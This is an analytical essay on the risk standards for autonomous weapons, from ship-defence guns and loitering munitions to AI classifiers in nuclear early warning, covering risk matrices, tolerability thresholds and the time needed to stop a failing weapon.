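# When autonomous weapons are acceptable, from tactical platforms to nuclear systems

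## The weapons, their military roles and their nuclear links

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Navies have used such weapons since the Cold War, mainly against missiles and submarines. In Ukraine, software now helps small drones recognise targets. Nuclear-armed states have also taken an interest in using artificial intelligence in the networks that warn them of a missile attack.

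An error rate of one in a thousand may be tolerable in one of these systems and intolerable in another. If a gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles fires wrongly at one alarm in a thousand, it usually wastes a burst of ammunition and at worst hits a friendly aircraft. The crew accept that risk because a missile they fail to stop may sink the ship. If a head of state relies on a program to detect a nuclear attack, one wrong assessment could contribute to a war that kills millions. An error rate also needs a unit, such as errors per assessment or per year, because some systems are used far more often than others. A program that made a new assessment every hour, with a false alarm in one out of a thousand, would produce about nine false alarms a year, whereas the gun may never be used in a thousand real engagements.

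### What makes a weapon autonomous

The definition above follows Directive 3000.09, the policy of the US Defense Department (now also called the War Department) on autonomy in weapons. Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The full definition, given in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), also covers weapons that an operator watches and can override. The 2012 version used the phrase "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the department had since dropped "human" but defined an operator as a person, which leaves the meaning much the same. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war 90 days to update the directive,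 so the wording may change again. No new version appears to be public.

Many weapons steer themselves to a target that a person has chosen. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes these semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones by when the target is chosen. A person chooses the target or group of targets before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its own target after a person activates it. A heat-seeking missile that a pilot fires at a particular aircraft is therefore semi-autonomous. The distinction is narrow, though, because a semi-autonomous weapon can still pick individual targets within a group. The CBU-105 bomb, which American forces used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small warheads over a group of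 armoured vehicles, and each warhead finds a vehicle for itself. By this definition the bomb is semi-autonomous, because a person chose the group.

Autonomy in navigation differs from autonomy in choosing targets. A drone that loses its radio link and GPS signal may still compare the ground below with stored images to find its way to a place its pilot picked. A drone chooses its own target if it arrives over an area, compares its camera view with a library of vehicle types and dives on a match. Automatic target recognition falls between the two, because software marks likely targets and a pilot decides which to attack. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, notes that a remotely operated drone is not an autonomous weapon if its operator makes every decision about targets and force.

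How far armies have gone along this scale is hard to establish. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, reports that navigation aids and target recognition are already routine in Ukraine. The paper is inconsistent about full autonomy. It states that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything by itself, with Russia's V2U the closest, but later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

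Specialists describe a person's role in using a weapon by their position relative to a "loop", the cycle of detecting, deciding and firing. A person in the loop must approve each attack, a person on the loop can intervene to stop one, and a person out of the loop can do neither. SAGE, the American air-defence network of the late 1950s, at first kept people in the loop. Its computers turned radar reports into tracks and highlighted the defences within range, and operators gave the order to attack. The Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have automatic modes that put the operator on the loop. The CAPTOR mine, which the US Navy fielded in 1979, left people out of the loop. It sat in deep water, listened for submarines and, in a war, would have released a torpedo at a hostile one. The human's position does not alone determine how dangerous a weapon is. CNAS rates the risk of a mistaken attack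 by CAPTOR as extremely low, because no civilian objects lay at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were.

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that states have no shared definition of human in the loop, human on the loop or human control. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV, describes a revised US targeting doctrine of April 2026. The doctrine describes an expected move from systems in which people initiate actions to systems in which AI initiates them under human monitoring. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", but that phrase does not specify which decisions are critical.

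International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to every attack, whatever the operator's position. The rule of distinction requires people who plan or order an attack to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and never to direct the attack at civilians. The rule of proportionality forbids them to attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions, such as checking the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Autonomy makes these duties harder to meet because, as Anews explains, the person who activates the weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. States are still debating, under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whether this problem calls for new rules, and they decide by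 consensus.

### Role, network and warhead

Arguments about autonomous weapons often merge three distinctions: whether a weapon's role is tactical or strategic, whether it acts alone or in a network, and whether it is conventional or nuclear.

A weapon has a tactical role when its user employs it in a local engagement and intends its effects to stay there. It has a strategic role when its use can alter the course of a war or the security of a state's nuclear forces. The weapon's size is a poor guide to its role. The missile defences of a 9,000-ton destroyer are tactical while they protect the destroyer, but a drone that one soldier can carry has a strategic role if it flies into a radar that the enemy relies on to detect a nuclear attack. In a 2025 paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer describe a case that involves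 no physical weapon, in which a state uses AI to mount a cyberattack on a space system that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, and the victim responds as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. Because role depends on the likely effects of a particular use, the same drone can change role from one sortie to the next without its user knowing.

A platform-level weapon is one that a person sends against a bounded target or area and that acts on its own sensors. A networked system consists of weapons, sensors and software that act on shared data. For example, Ukraine's battlefield management software, Delta, draws on drones, commercial satellites, acoustic detectors, allied intelligence and reports that civilians send through chatbots, according to CSIS. In such a network, software far from the munition may choose the target. Bondar and Mande therefore want the US definition of an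 autonomous weapon to cover any software that can select and engage targets. They also want the United States to build such software faster, but their observation about where the choice happens doesn't depend on that. A network need not be strategic; for example, three launchers that share one radar picture may defend a single airfield.

States have blurred the boundary between conventional and nuclear weapons. Some conventional and nuclear forces depend on the same launchers, sensors or command posts, which specialists call entanglement. Russia's Iskander system, one of SIPRI's examples, launches short-range missiles with either kind of warhead. The United States uses the same early-warning satellites to detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and it uses nuclear-capable stealth bombers for conventional strikes on ships. A purely conventional weapon can therefore damage something that a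 nuclear force depends on.

### Nuclear command and the kinds of escalation

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people and systems that warn of attack, support decision-making and transmit orders. Countries define it differently. Su and colleagues write that in China the term refers mainly to software and applications for command and control, while the American definition covers the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning, decision-making and directing forces.

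Such a system works in six stages. In sensing, satellites detect the heat of rocket engines and ground radars then track the objects in flight. In warning assessment, officers and their software judge whether the signals mean an attack, a test, a space launch or a fault. In decision support, staff tell the leader what seems to be coming, how much time remains and what the options are. In authorization, whoever holds the power to order nuclear use decides whether to do so. In transmission, the order goes to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers, with codes that prove it is genuine. In delivery, a missile, aircraft or torpedo takes the warhead to its target. Delivery lies at the edge of NC3, and SIPRI treats autonomy in delivery vehicles as a separate source of risk. Discussion of AI in NC3 itself has centred on warning, targeting and decision support.

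These systems affect strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first. This stability depends heavily on each state's confidence that it could retaliate after an attack, known as a second strike. A government that fears it will soon lose its nuclear forces has a reason to use them early. Su and colleagues use a wider definition, which also requires that no state has an incentive to build up its arsenal.

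A conflict escalates when it grows in intensity or scope past a threshold that one side considers important. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it, inadvertent when a state acts on purpose but does not foresee that the act will cross its rival's threshold, and accidental when it results from a mistaken or unauthorized action. If a commander uses drones to destroy an air-defence radar without knowing that it also provides nuclear warning, the escalation is inadvertent. If the commander had sent the drones after a fuel truck and they had struck the radar by mistake, it would be accidental. The state that lost the radar may be unable to tell these cases apart. Thresholds also differ between states. China has declared that it will use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack, while Russia and the United States reserve the option of using them first.

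### Five systems

A close-in defensive gun, such as the American Phalanx, is a ship's last protection against missiles that get past its other defences. Its radar searches the surrounding air for objects whose speed and course match those of an incoming missile, and the rapid-fire gun shoots at them. The radar also tracks the gun's shells so that the system can correct its aim. All this takes seconds, so the crew choose the automatic mode beforehand and stand ready to stop it.

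A loitering munition that finds its own target flies to an area that a person has marked out, searches it, compares its sensor readings with a stored library of target signatures and dives into a match. Other loitering munitions send video to an operator who picks the target, so they are not autonomous. CNAS describes LOCAAS, an American design intended to hunt mobile missile launchers, which could fly out 70 miles and search an area of 62 square miles. It did well in tests, but defence leaders never fielded it because they feared it would attack the wrong objects, especially in wider or longer searches.

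A networked air-defence battery links radars, a control post and launchers that may be far apart. Software merges the radar data into one picture, separates friendly from hostile tracks, ranks the threats and assigns interceptors to them. In automatic mode, it also fires unless an operator intervenes. Patriot, which shot down allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003, is the best-known example. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, notes that the Defense Department used to exempt such supervised defences from high-level review only if people were beside the weapon and could shut it down by hand. Since 2023, it has extended the exemption to networked weapons with nobody beside them.

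An AI classifier for nuclear early warning estimates how likely it is that satellite and radar data show a missile attack. Its designers set a threshold above which it raises the alarm. Lowering the threshold produces more false positives (alarms without an attack) but fewer false negatives (attacks without an alarm). The officers who receive the alarm may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. States keep such software secret, so this description covers a general type of classifier rather than a particular product.

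Russia's Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo designed to reach distant targets, will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. If commanders fix the target before launch, however, it is autonomous only in navigation, and on a strict reading it is not an autonomous weapon. The classifier is not one either, because it attacks nothing, so the standard definition fits least well the two systems whose failure could do the most harm.

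| System | Usual role | Alone or networked | Nuclear link | Usual position of the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in gun | Tactical | Alone | None in ordinary use | On the loop, with seconds to act |
| Loitering munition | Tactical, unless the target serves nuclear forces | Alone | Through its target | Out of the loop, unless a data link allows a recall |
| Air-defence battery | Tactical, unless it guards or hits strategic assets | Networked | Through what it defends or shoots down | In or on the loop, depending on the mode |
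| Warning classifier | Strategic | Networked | Part of NC3 | In the loop, if people assess each alarm |
| Nuclear torpedo | Strategic | Alone | Nuclear warhead | In the loop at launch; afterwards uncertain |

Risk tolerance is how much risk a commander or a public will accept from such a system for a given benefit. Several criteria affect it. The size and likelihood of harm are how much damage a failure could do and how often to expect one. Controllability is people's ability to notice that a system is failing and stop it before it does serious harm. Reversibility is how well they can recall an action before it takes effect or repair the damage afterwards. The spread of errors is how far one mistake can travel through shared data, software or orders. Escalation risk is the chance that the system's use or failure will push a conflict past a threshold that one side considers important.

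## Scoring risk and the problem of nuclear harm

Safety engineers usually rate a risk by combining the severity of a possible harm with its likelihood. The method works best for accidents that happen often enough for engineers to measure their frequency. Nuclear war would do far more harm than any such accident, and nobody has the data to estimate its likelihood with confidence. A scale that suits a ship's gun may therefore give absurd results for a classifier used in nuclear early warning.

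Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues applied the method to autonomous weapons in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They borrowed its structure from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, because climate risks also depend on many interacting factors and on the places and people concerned. Their approach has three components: risk magnitude, which is the severity of a harm combined with its likelihood; background knowledge, which is the quality of the evidence behind those estimates; and risk appetite, which is a community's tolerance for risk. A regulator could use all three to decide whether a weapon should face a ban, conditions on its use or only a voluntary code of conduct.

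### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response

Four determinants make up the magnitude of a risk:

- **Hazard** is anything about the weapon that could cause harm. Examples are a large payload, a long mission far from its operators, and software that goes on learning after deployment, which may perform better but is harder to predict.
- **Exposure** covers whatever lies within the hazard's reach, including civilians, soldiers, bridges and groundwater. Blanchard and colleagues also count legal principles such as distinction, which a weapon can undermine.
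- **Vulnerability** is what makes those people or things easy to harm. Civilians who cannot afford to leave a combat zone are more vulnerable than those who can, and so are troops with little training on the weapon.
- **Response** consists of measures that reduce the risk, such as geographical limits in the software, a remote shutdown or an outside audit.

A loitering munition over an empty desert presents the same hazard as an identical one over a town, but exposure is higher over the town. If the town has a hospital whose patients cannot leave, vulnerability is higher too. A timer that ends the mission after ten minutes is a response that lowers the risk in both places.

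Blanchard and colleagues call the individual risk factors "drivers." Drivers may add to the total risk independently, make each other worse, or set off a chain of others, as when a malfunction leads to several unintended attacks. Risks from outside the weapon also count. A government under political pressure may field a weapon before testing it in all the conditions it will face, and allies on a joint mission may follow different rules. Regulation can also add risk, because a ban might prevent the use of a weapon that would have harmed fewer civilians.

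These determinants suit close-in guns, loitering munitions and air-defence batteries. They are harder to apply to a nuclear-warning classifier, which has no payload or range. An analyst would have to trace the hazard through the officers who read the classifier's output and the leader who acts on their advice, and then count the populations of at least two countries as exposed.

### The matrix and the adjustment for knowledge

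Blanchard and colleagues combine severity and likelihood in a matrix, a table that rates each pairing of the two. They adapted it from one in the risk analysis literature and offer its categories as an illustration.

| Severity | Likelihood 0–0.20 | 0.20–0.40 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.60–0.80 | 0.80–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
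| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

All four determinants affect severity, while likelihood depends mainly on hazard and response. The published table has a percentage sign beside the likelihood scale, but the scale runs from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), so 0.20 must mean 20% rather than 0.2%.

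Two analysts may place the same weapon in different cells because severity and likelihood both involve judgement. To make that judgement visible, Blanchard and colleagues use a correction from the risk researcher Terje Aven. Analysts grade the knowledge behind an estimate as strong, medium or weak, based on the data, the soundness of the assumptions, the accuracy of the models and the agreement among experts, and then adjust the likelihood to reflect that grade. In the paper's example, analysts put the chance of a weapon choosing a wrong target in the lowest band, based on weak knowledge, and the chance of an enemy deceiving the weapon's software one band higher, based on strong knowledge. After the adjustment, the two risks could count as equal.

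### How much risk a community will tolerate

To judge whether a risk is acceptable once it has been rated, Blanchard and colleagues draw on a three-band scheme from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set out in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). If a risk is unacceptable, HSE rules out the activity whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. People put up with a tolerable risk in return for benefits, provided those responsible keep it as low as reasonably practicable and review it periodically. A broadly acceptable risk is one that people regard as trivial in daily life. HSE said in 2025 that it was republishing the scheme online and did not intend to change its principles.

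HSE puts the border between broadly acceptable and tolerable risk at a one in a million chance of death per person per year. The border between tolerable and unacceptable is about one in 1,000 a year for workers and one in 10,000 for members of the public exposed to a risk that others impose. HSE also considers an accident at a major industrial site intolerable if it could kill 50 people or more and its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 a year. It calls these figures guidelines and notes that what people tolerate may differ between peace and war.

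Blanchard and colleagues propose to find a community's tolerance for a particular weapon by weighing the principles it endangers against the interests it serves. They use a formula by the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

W_x,y = (I_x × W_x) / (C_y × W_y)

- **x** stands for the principle at risk, such as distinction, and **y** for the competing interest, such as national security.
- **I_x** is how seriously the weapon would interfere with the principle in a concrete situation. The risk magnitude largely determines it.
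- **W_x** is the value that the community gives the principle in the abstract, apart from any situation.
- **C_y** is how important it is to satisfy the competing interest in that situation.
- **W_y** is the abstract value of the competing interest.
- **W_x,y** is the result. The higher it is, the stronger the case for protecting the principle and the lower the tolerance for the weapon.

Suppose a community values distinction and national security equally, so W_x and W_y are both 1. The scores in this example are invented and can be 1, 2 or 4. An officer wants to send a loitering munition after a supply truck in a crowded town. The threat to distinction scores 4 and the truck's military importance scores 1. Dividing the first score by the second gives 4, so the community should refuse. If the target is instead a missile launcher in an empty desert, the threat scores 1 and the launcher's importance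 scores 4. The result is 0.25, which favours using the munition.

Blanchard and colleagues decline to assign real numbers because states have not agreed on the risks of autonomous weapons and any figures might look arbitrary. They would leave thresholds to a forum of armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations, but admit that it is hard to say who belongs to a global community. Who sets the values matters most in nuclear cases, because they list strategic deterrence as a possible competing interest. A government that fears a disarming first strike would score deterrence very highly and so calculate a high tolerance for the system, while a neutral neighbour could use the same formula and calculate a low one.

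### Where the matrix fails

The matrix fails when the harm is nuclear war. A classifier with a 10% chance of contributing to such a war would be rated "low", because the severity is "major" and the likelihood is below 20%. A classifier with a one-in-a-billion chance would get the same rating, although it is 100 million times less likely to contribute to the war. "Light" harm with a likelihood of 65% would be rated "high", above both. The error would carry over into Alexy's formula, because a low risk magnitude produces a low score for interference.

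Bands this wide may be good enough for a single conventional weapon, because soldiers use it repeatedly, the harm from any one failure is limited, and the failures soon show whether the estimate was right. If a munition strikes the wrong vehicle on several of its first missions, the commander can withdraw it. However, the published matrix does not specify whether its likelihoods apply to each shot or to a weapon's whole service life.

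A nuclear system differs in all these respects. Any credible estimate of its yearly risk falls in the lowest likelihood band, so the scale cannot distinguish a good system from a very bad one. The top severity category has no upper limit, so a strike that kills a hundred people is in the same row as a war that kills a hundred million. Nobody can wait for a few failures and then correct the estimate.

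Some of these faults affect risk matrices in general. The risk analyst Anthony Cox argued in 2008 that they often give the same rating to very different risks and sometimes rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's paper, says a matrix can rank risks less accurately than a random draw when the severe harms are also the unlikely ones. Military automation tends to follow that pattern, with frequent small errors and rare catastrophes. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) adds that people favour matrices when they have little or no data, as is the case for anyone assessing nuclear risk.

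Blanchard and colleagues cite Cox, call their matrix an initial framework, and mention two possible repairs. Analysts could blur the edges of the categories, so that a small change in an estimate no longer causes a jump in the rating, or replace the categories with continuous scales and mark the uncertainty on them. A continuous scale would help with nuclear risk if each step divided the likelihood by ten, because one in ten and one in a billion would then be far apart. The adjustment for knowledge also helps. If analysts moved the classifier one band to the right because they know so little about it, its rating would rise from "low" to "high". But this adjustment depends on analysts admitting how little they know, and it still gives the same rating to a chance of one in ten and a chance of one in a billion.

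The US military's standard for system safety, *MIL-STD-882E*, avoids the worst of these results. Its matrix rates a catastrophic harm as a "medium" risk even if its probability is below one in a million, and only eliminating the hazard removes that rating. But the catastrophic category starts at a single death or a loss of $10 million, so a fatal accident on a gun deck gets the same severity rating as a nuclear war.

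### Expected deaths and accumulated risk

An analyst could drop the categories and multiply probability by deaths instead. In an invented example, an army's defensive weapons fire 10,000 times a year, one firing in 1,000 goes wrong, and each error kills three people. That gives ten errors and 30 expected deaths a year. A nuclear warning system with a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a war that kills 10 million people has an expected toll of ten deaths a year, so by this measure it is three times safer.

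The comparison depends on the estimated chance of war, which nobody can check. If that chance were four in a million instead of one, the expected toll would be 40 deaths and the ranking would reverse. The army can count its errors and learn within months whether its estimate of one in 1,000 was right, but a state could operate the warning system for a century without an accident and still be unable to tell one in a million from four in a million.

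An average also doesn't show how the deaths are spread over time. The army would lose about 30 people in a typical year, and could investigate each error and change the weapon. The warning system would kill nobody in almost every year, but in a rare year it would kill perhaps 10 million people at once.

Whether the invented warning system would meet HSE's limits depends on the choice of measure. In a country of 100 million people, it would expose each person to a yearly risk of death of about one in 10 million, which is well inside the broadly acceptable band. But it would exceed the limit for disasters a thousandfold if the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. The limit of one in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths would then shrink to one in a billion for 10 million deaths, which is 200,000 times as many. This is only an analogy, because HSE wrote the disaster limit for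 industrial sites and does not extend it to war.

Small yearly risks also accumulate. If p is the chance of a disaster in one year, the chance of avoiding it that year is 1 − p. The chance of avoiding it for n years in a row is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one disaster in that time is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

To use invented values, if p, the yearly chance of disaster, were 1%, the chance of at least one disaster in 50 years would be about 39%. If p were 0.1%, it would be about 5%. The number of systems matters as much as the number of years. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states ran a system with a yearly chance of 0.1%, the 50-year chance of at least one disaster would be about 36%.

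The formula simplifies by assuming that p stays the same and that one year's outcome does not affect the next. In practice, danger rises in a crisis, and a near miss may lead a government to repair its system or to distrust its rival more. The calculation is still useful for showing that a yearly chance of 1% is not small when a nuclear warning system may stay in service for decades.

### Reasons for a stricter nuclear standard

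One reason to demand more of nuclear systems is that their worst outcomes are so bad that a reasonable person may refuse to risk them for routine savings. HSE accepts this kind of reasoning. It holds that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood", and it faults pure cost-benefit analysis for setting no upper limit on risk. A very low limit would avoid the objection that zero risk is impossible while nuclear weapons exist, since a launch system always has some chance of error.

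The irreversibility of nuclear harm strengthens the case. An army that shoots down a friendly aircraft can compensate the families and change its procedures, but after a nuclear exchange there may be no government left to do either.

Knowledge is weakest where the harm is greatest, as a comparison of the five systems shows:

| System | Harm from a bad failure | Evidence about how often it fails |
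|---|---|---|
| Close-in gun | Loss of a friendly aircraft | Repeated test firings |
| Loitering munition | Deaths near a wrong target; far more if the target serves nuclear forces | Trials, which may not match wartime conditions |
| Air-defence battery | Loss of an airliner or allied aircraft | Exercises, simulations and some combat |
| Warning classifier | A contribution to nuclear war | Test launches and false alarms, but no real nuclear attack |
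| Nuclear torpedo | A nuclear explosion and perhaps a war | Trials that governments keep secret |

Su and colleagues report a common concern that there have been too few nuclear crises to train AI systems on. Hruby and Miller (2021) point out in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that developers can fill gaps with simulated data, but someone must first decide what an attack or a failed sensor would look like. According to *MIL-STD-882E*, past data cannot yield the probability that a given software function will fail, so the standard forbids engineers to assess software by severity and probability alone. They must also consider how much control the software has over the hardware.

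The deaths would also fall on people with no part in the conflict. A ship's gun protects the crew who bear its risk, but people in a neutral country downwind of a nuclear war get no such protection, and nobody asks for their consent. HSE makes a similar distinction by setting a risk limit for the public that is ten times stricter than its limit for workers.

The United States already holds one part of its nuclear forces, the warheads, to a much stricter standard. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, the chance that a warhead explodes prematurely in normal conditions must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime. In an accident such as a fire or a plane crash, the limit is one in a million. Even risks this small add up across an arsenal. If 4,000 warheads each just met the lifetime standard, the chance that at least one would explode prematurely would be about four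 in a million.

Engineers can support such low accident probabilities for a warhead because its safety rests largely on passive parts. One switch responds only to a unique pattern of electrical pulses, which a person has to enter because the weapon does not store it. Another component fails early in a fire and leaves the warhead unable to explode. Warning software has no comparable physical barrier against a wrong assessment. The warhead standard is therefore a precedent for setting strict limits, but it does not show that anyone could prove a classifier equally safe.

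A stricter standard has drawbacks too. If it applied only to new AI, a state might keep an older system that makes more mistakes. A rule aimed only at false alarms could also lead designers to accept more missed attacks. For these reasons, it seems better to judge the whole warning system and compare it with the one it would replace.

### One standard or several

If the probability and size of the harm are what matter, a regulator might not need the labels "tactical" and "strategic". One limit on expected harm, with extra weight for catastrophe, could cover every weapon. The gun would pass because its errors do little damage, and most nuclear systems would have to meet a much lower failure rate. The labels can also mislead. A looser rule for "tactical" weapons would not account for the damage that conventional weapons can do to nuclear command systems, and Su and colleagues warn that AI could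 give even states without nuclear weapons the tools to do such damage.

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, make a similar case for nuclear command. They argue that a promise to keep a human in the loop does not guarantee any particular level of safety, and that states should instead agree on a maximum chance of accidental launch, for example one in 10 million a year, and each decide how to meet it. Their model is civil nuclear regulation. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that a reactor should have less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of a large radioactive release, but did not prescribe a reactor design to achieve it.

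To check a system against such a limit, analysts would draw an event tree, a diagram of the steps from an initial fault to an accident. Suppose, again with invented figures, that software reports a nonexistent threat once a year. Backup systems miss one in 100 of these errors, officers miss one in 100 of those that remain, and leaders act on one in 100 of those that reach them. The yearly chance of an accidental launch is then one in a million, ten times the proposed limit. But if the officers rely on the same faulty data as the backup systems, they may miss nearly every error that gets through, and the chance rises towards one in 10,000. The estimate depends on how often the safeguards fail together, which is difficult to measure in peacetime.

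Saltini and Pan concede that such methods handle human and organisational failures poorly, and that states may find the risk impossible to quantify. They also accept that even a risk of one in 10 million might be too high. They think trying to quantify it would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

The main reason to keep role labels is that these estimates are uncertain. An official deciding whether to buy or deploy a weapon usually knows its purpose long before anyone knows its failure rate, so role is a usable proxy for effects. *MIL-STD-882E* uses a similar proxy, having engineers grade software by its degree of control because they cannot calculate its chance of failure.

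Different rules can also follow from the same principles. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) reject a single standard of human control for all autonomous weapons because it would be too strict for some and too lax for others. They would accept milder control for certain defences against rockets and missiles than for weapons that look for targets among civilians, but they would derive both rules from the same legal and ethical principles. British safety regulation has a similar structure. According to HSE's guidance on nuclear power stations, in the edition published by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), all industries need clear limits on risk, but the limits need not be identical.

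A proxy will sometimes be wrong, and "nuclear" is a broad label that covers uses of AI with different levels of risk. Hruby and Miller assess these uses one at a time. They consider AI that makes communications more reliable or supports decisions to be relatively low in risk, but they would avoid automated retaliatory launch altogether and ban fully autonomous nuclear weapon systems until the technology is better understood. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) likewise separates useful work, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance, from decisions about nuclear use, which should remain under meaningful human control.

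The most workable arrangement is to set the initial standard by a system's role and revise it based on evidence about the system's effects. A program that schedules repairs at a missile base could then face lighter rules than a warning classifier, provided its errors cannot affect the warning or launch systems. A small drone that ordinarily counts as tactical would have to meet the nuclear standard before a commander sent it near a radar that might also be used to detect nuclear attacks. Blanchard and colleagues' framework could help sort systems this way, and they suggest it could also inform the proposed two-tier treaty, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. For nuclear systems, though, the framework would first need a likelihood scale that distinguishes a probability of one in ten from one in a billion.

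## Controllability and the time to stop a failing weapon

The danger an autonomous weapon poses depends on how often it fails and on whether people can stop it before it does much harm. Their ability to stop it, called controllability, depends largely on how quickly the weapon attacks and how long its operators need to recognize that something is wrong and act.

### Damage before correction

Scharre argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that operators can control an autonomous weapon only if they can predict how it will behave and correct it when the prediction is wrong. Prediction lets them avoid using the weapon where it will fail. Correction often comes too late to prevent the first wrong attack, but it may prevent the next one. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm that a failing weapon can do before anyone corrects it. This depends on the weapon's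 armament, targets and surroundings, the delay before correction, the speed of its attacks, the ammunition it carries and the distance it can cover.

Scharre gives no formula, but part of his account reduces to a simple one:

N = min(M, r × d)

- **N** is the largest number of wrong attacks the weapon can make before someone stops it.
- **M** is the number of attacks its ammunition allows.
- **r** is the rate at which it attacks.
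- **d** is the delay between the start of the failure and the moment a person stops the weapon.

Two invented examples illustrate the calculation. A loitering munition with one warhead has an M of 1, so it can make at most one wrong attack, even if nobody can contact it for two hours. An air-defence battery that fires every 10 seconds, with a crew who need 60 seconds to stop it, can make about six wrong attacks. It could make four if it had only four interceptors left, or about two if the crew cut the delay to 20 seconds.

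N is an upper limit because it assumes every shot after the failure goes to a wrong target. It counts attacks, not deaths, so a nuclear torpedo and the loitering munition both have an N of 1. It also applies to each weapon separately, so an army that launched 50 munitions with the same software fault could make 50 wrong attacks before it learned of the first.

The delay includes the time to diagnose the failure as well as the time to shut the weapon down. In the battery example, if the crew spent 50 seconds working out what was happening and 10 seconds shutting the battery down, a faster off switch would save little. Diagnosis can take far longer. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station, the operators worked in a control room with some 2,000 alarms. Scharre recounts that they took eight minutes to discover that one cooling valve was closed, and two hours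 and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. A battery that fired every 10 seconds for eight minutes would fire 48 times, if it had that many interceptors.

Scharre also compares four weapons that could carry the same radar-seeking sensor and make the same mistake, but with very different amounts of possible damage. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar whose position its operator knows or suspects, so it has little opportunity to find a wrong one. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. Like the HARM, it can hit only one radar, but it is more likely to come across a wrong one, and its operators may be unable to recall it. A hypothetical drone with several missiles and no need for approval could go on attacking wrong radars until it ran out of missiles. If the same drone had to radio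 each target to a controller for approval, the controller could refuse further attacks after one mistake.

### Means of control and how they fail

The simplest controls are limits that people set before launch. According to CNAS, American designers have restricted autonomous weapons to certain classes of target, a search area and a search time. An enemy cannot jam these limits because they need no radio link. But they depend on what the commander knew at launch. A bus may drive into the area ten minutes later, or an enemy may disguise a decoy as a vehicle in the weapon's target library. The larger the area and the longer the search, the more the situation can change, which was the worry about the LOCAAS munition.

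A data link lets an operator watch an attack and call it off. Scharre cites a case from NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in April 1999, when an American aircrew launched a guided weapon at the reported position of a Serbian radar. One crew member steered it using the picture from its infrared camera. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, he steered the weapon into an empty field.

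According to CNAS, a data link could have solved LOCAAS's problem, but it would have raised the cost and introduced new vulnerabilities. An enemy can jam a link or try to take it over, and radio works badly under water. Designers therefore have to decide what a weapon will do if it loses contact. Scharre distinguishes three designs:

- A **fail-safe** weapon attacks only targets that people have already approved.
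- A **fail-dangerous** weapon does the same but may also use limited force to defend itself.
- A **fail-deadly** weapon goes on to find and attack new targets.

An enemy who jams a supervised fail-deadly weapon makes it fully autonomous. Scharre doubts that armed forces often need such weapons for offensive missions. Jam-resistant links have limited range and bandwidth, but they could still send an image of a target to a person in a nearby aircraft, who could approve or refuse the attack.

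By Scharre's count in 2016, at least 30 countries had air defences with a supervised automatic mode. The crews usually work on the same ship, base or vehicle as the weapon, so they can disable it by hand if its software stops responding. Remote supervisors can stop the weapon only through its software, and a hacker who took control of it might lock them out. Supervision also fails if the weapon acts faster than its crew can react. Scharre compares this to a self-driving car in dense motorway traffic, where a steering wheel gives an inattentive passenger "merely the illusion of control".

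Air-defence commanders also control their units through standing orders. The American Mind's *Machines Under Command*, an opinion piece in a publication of the Claremont Institute, a conservative American think tank, explains the three orders:

- Under **weapons hold**, a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.
- Under **weapons tight**, it may fire only at targets positively identified as hostile.
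- Under **weapons free**, it may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly.

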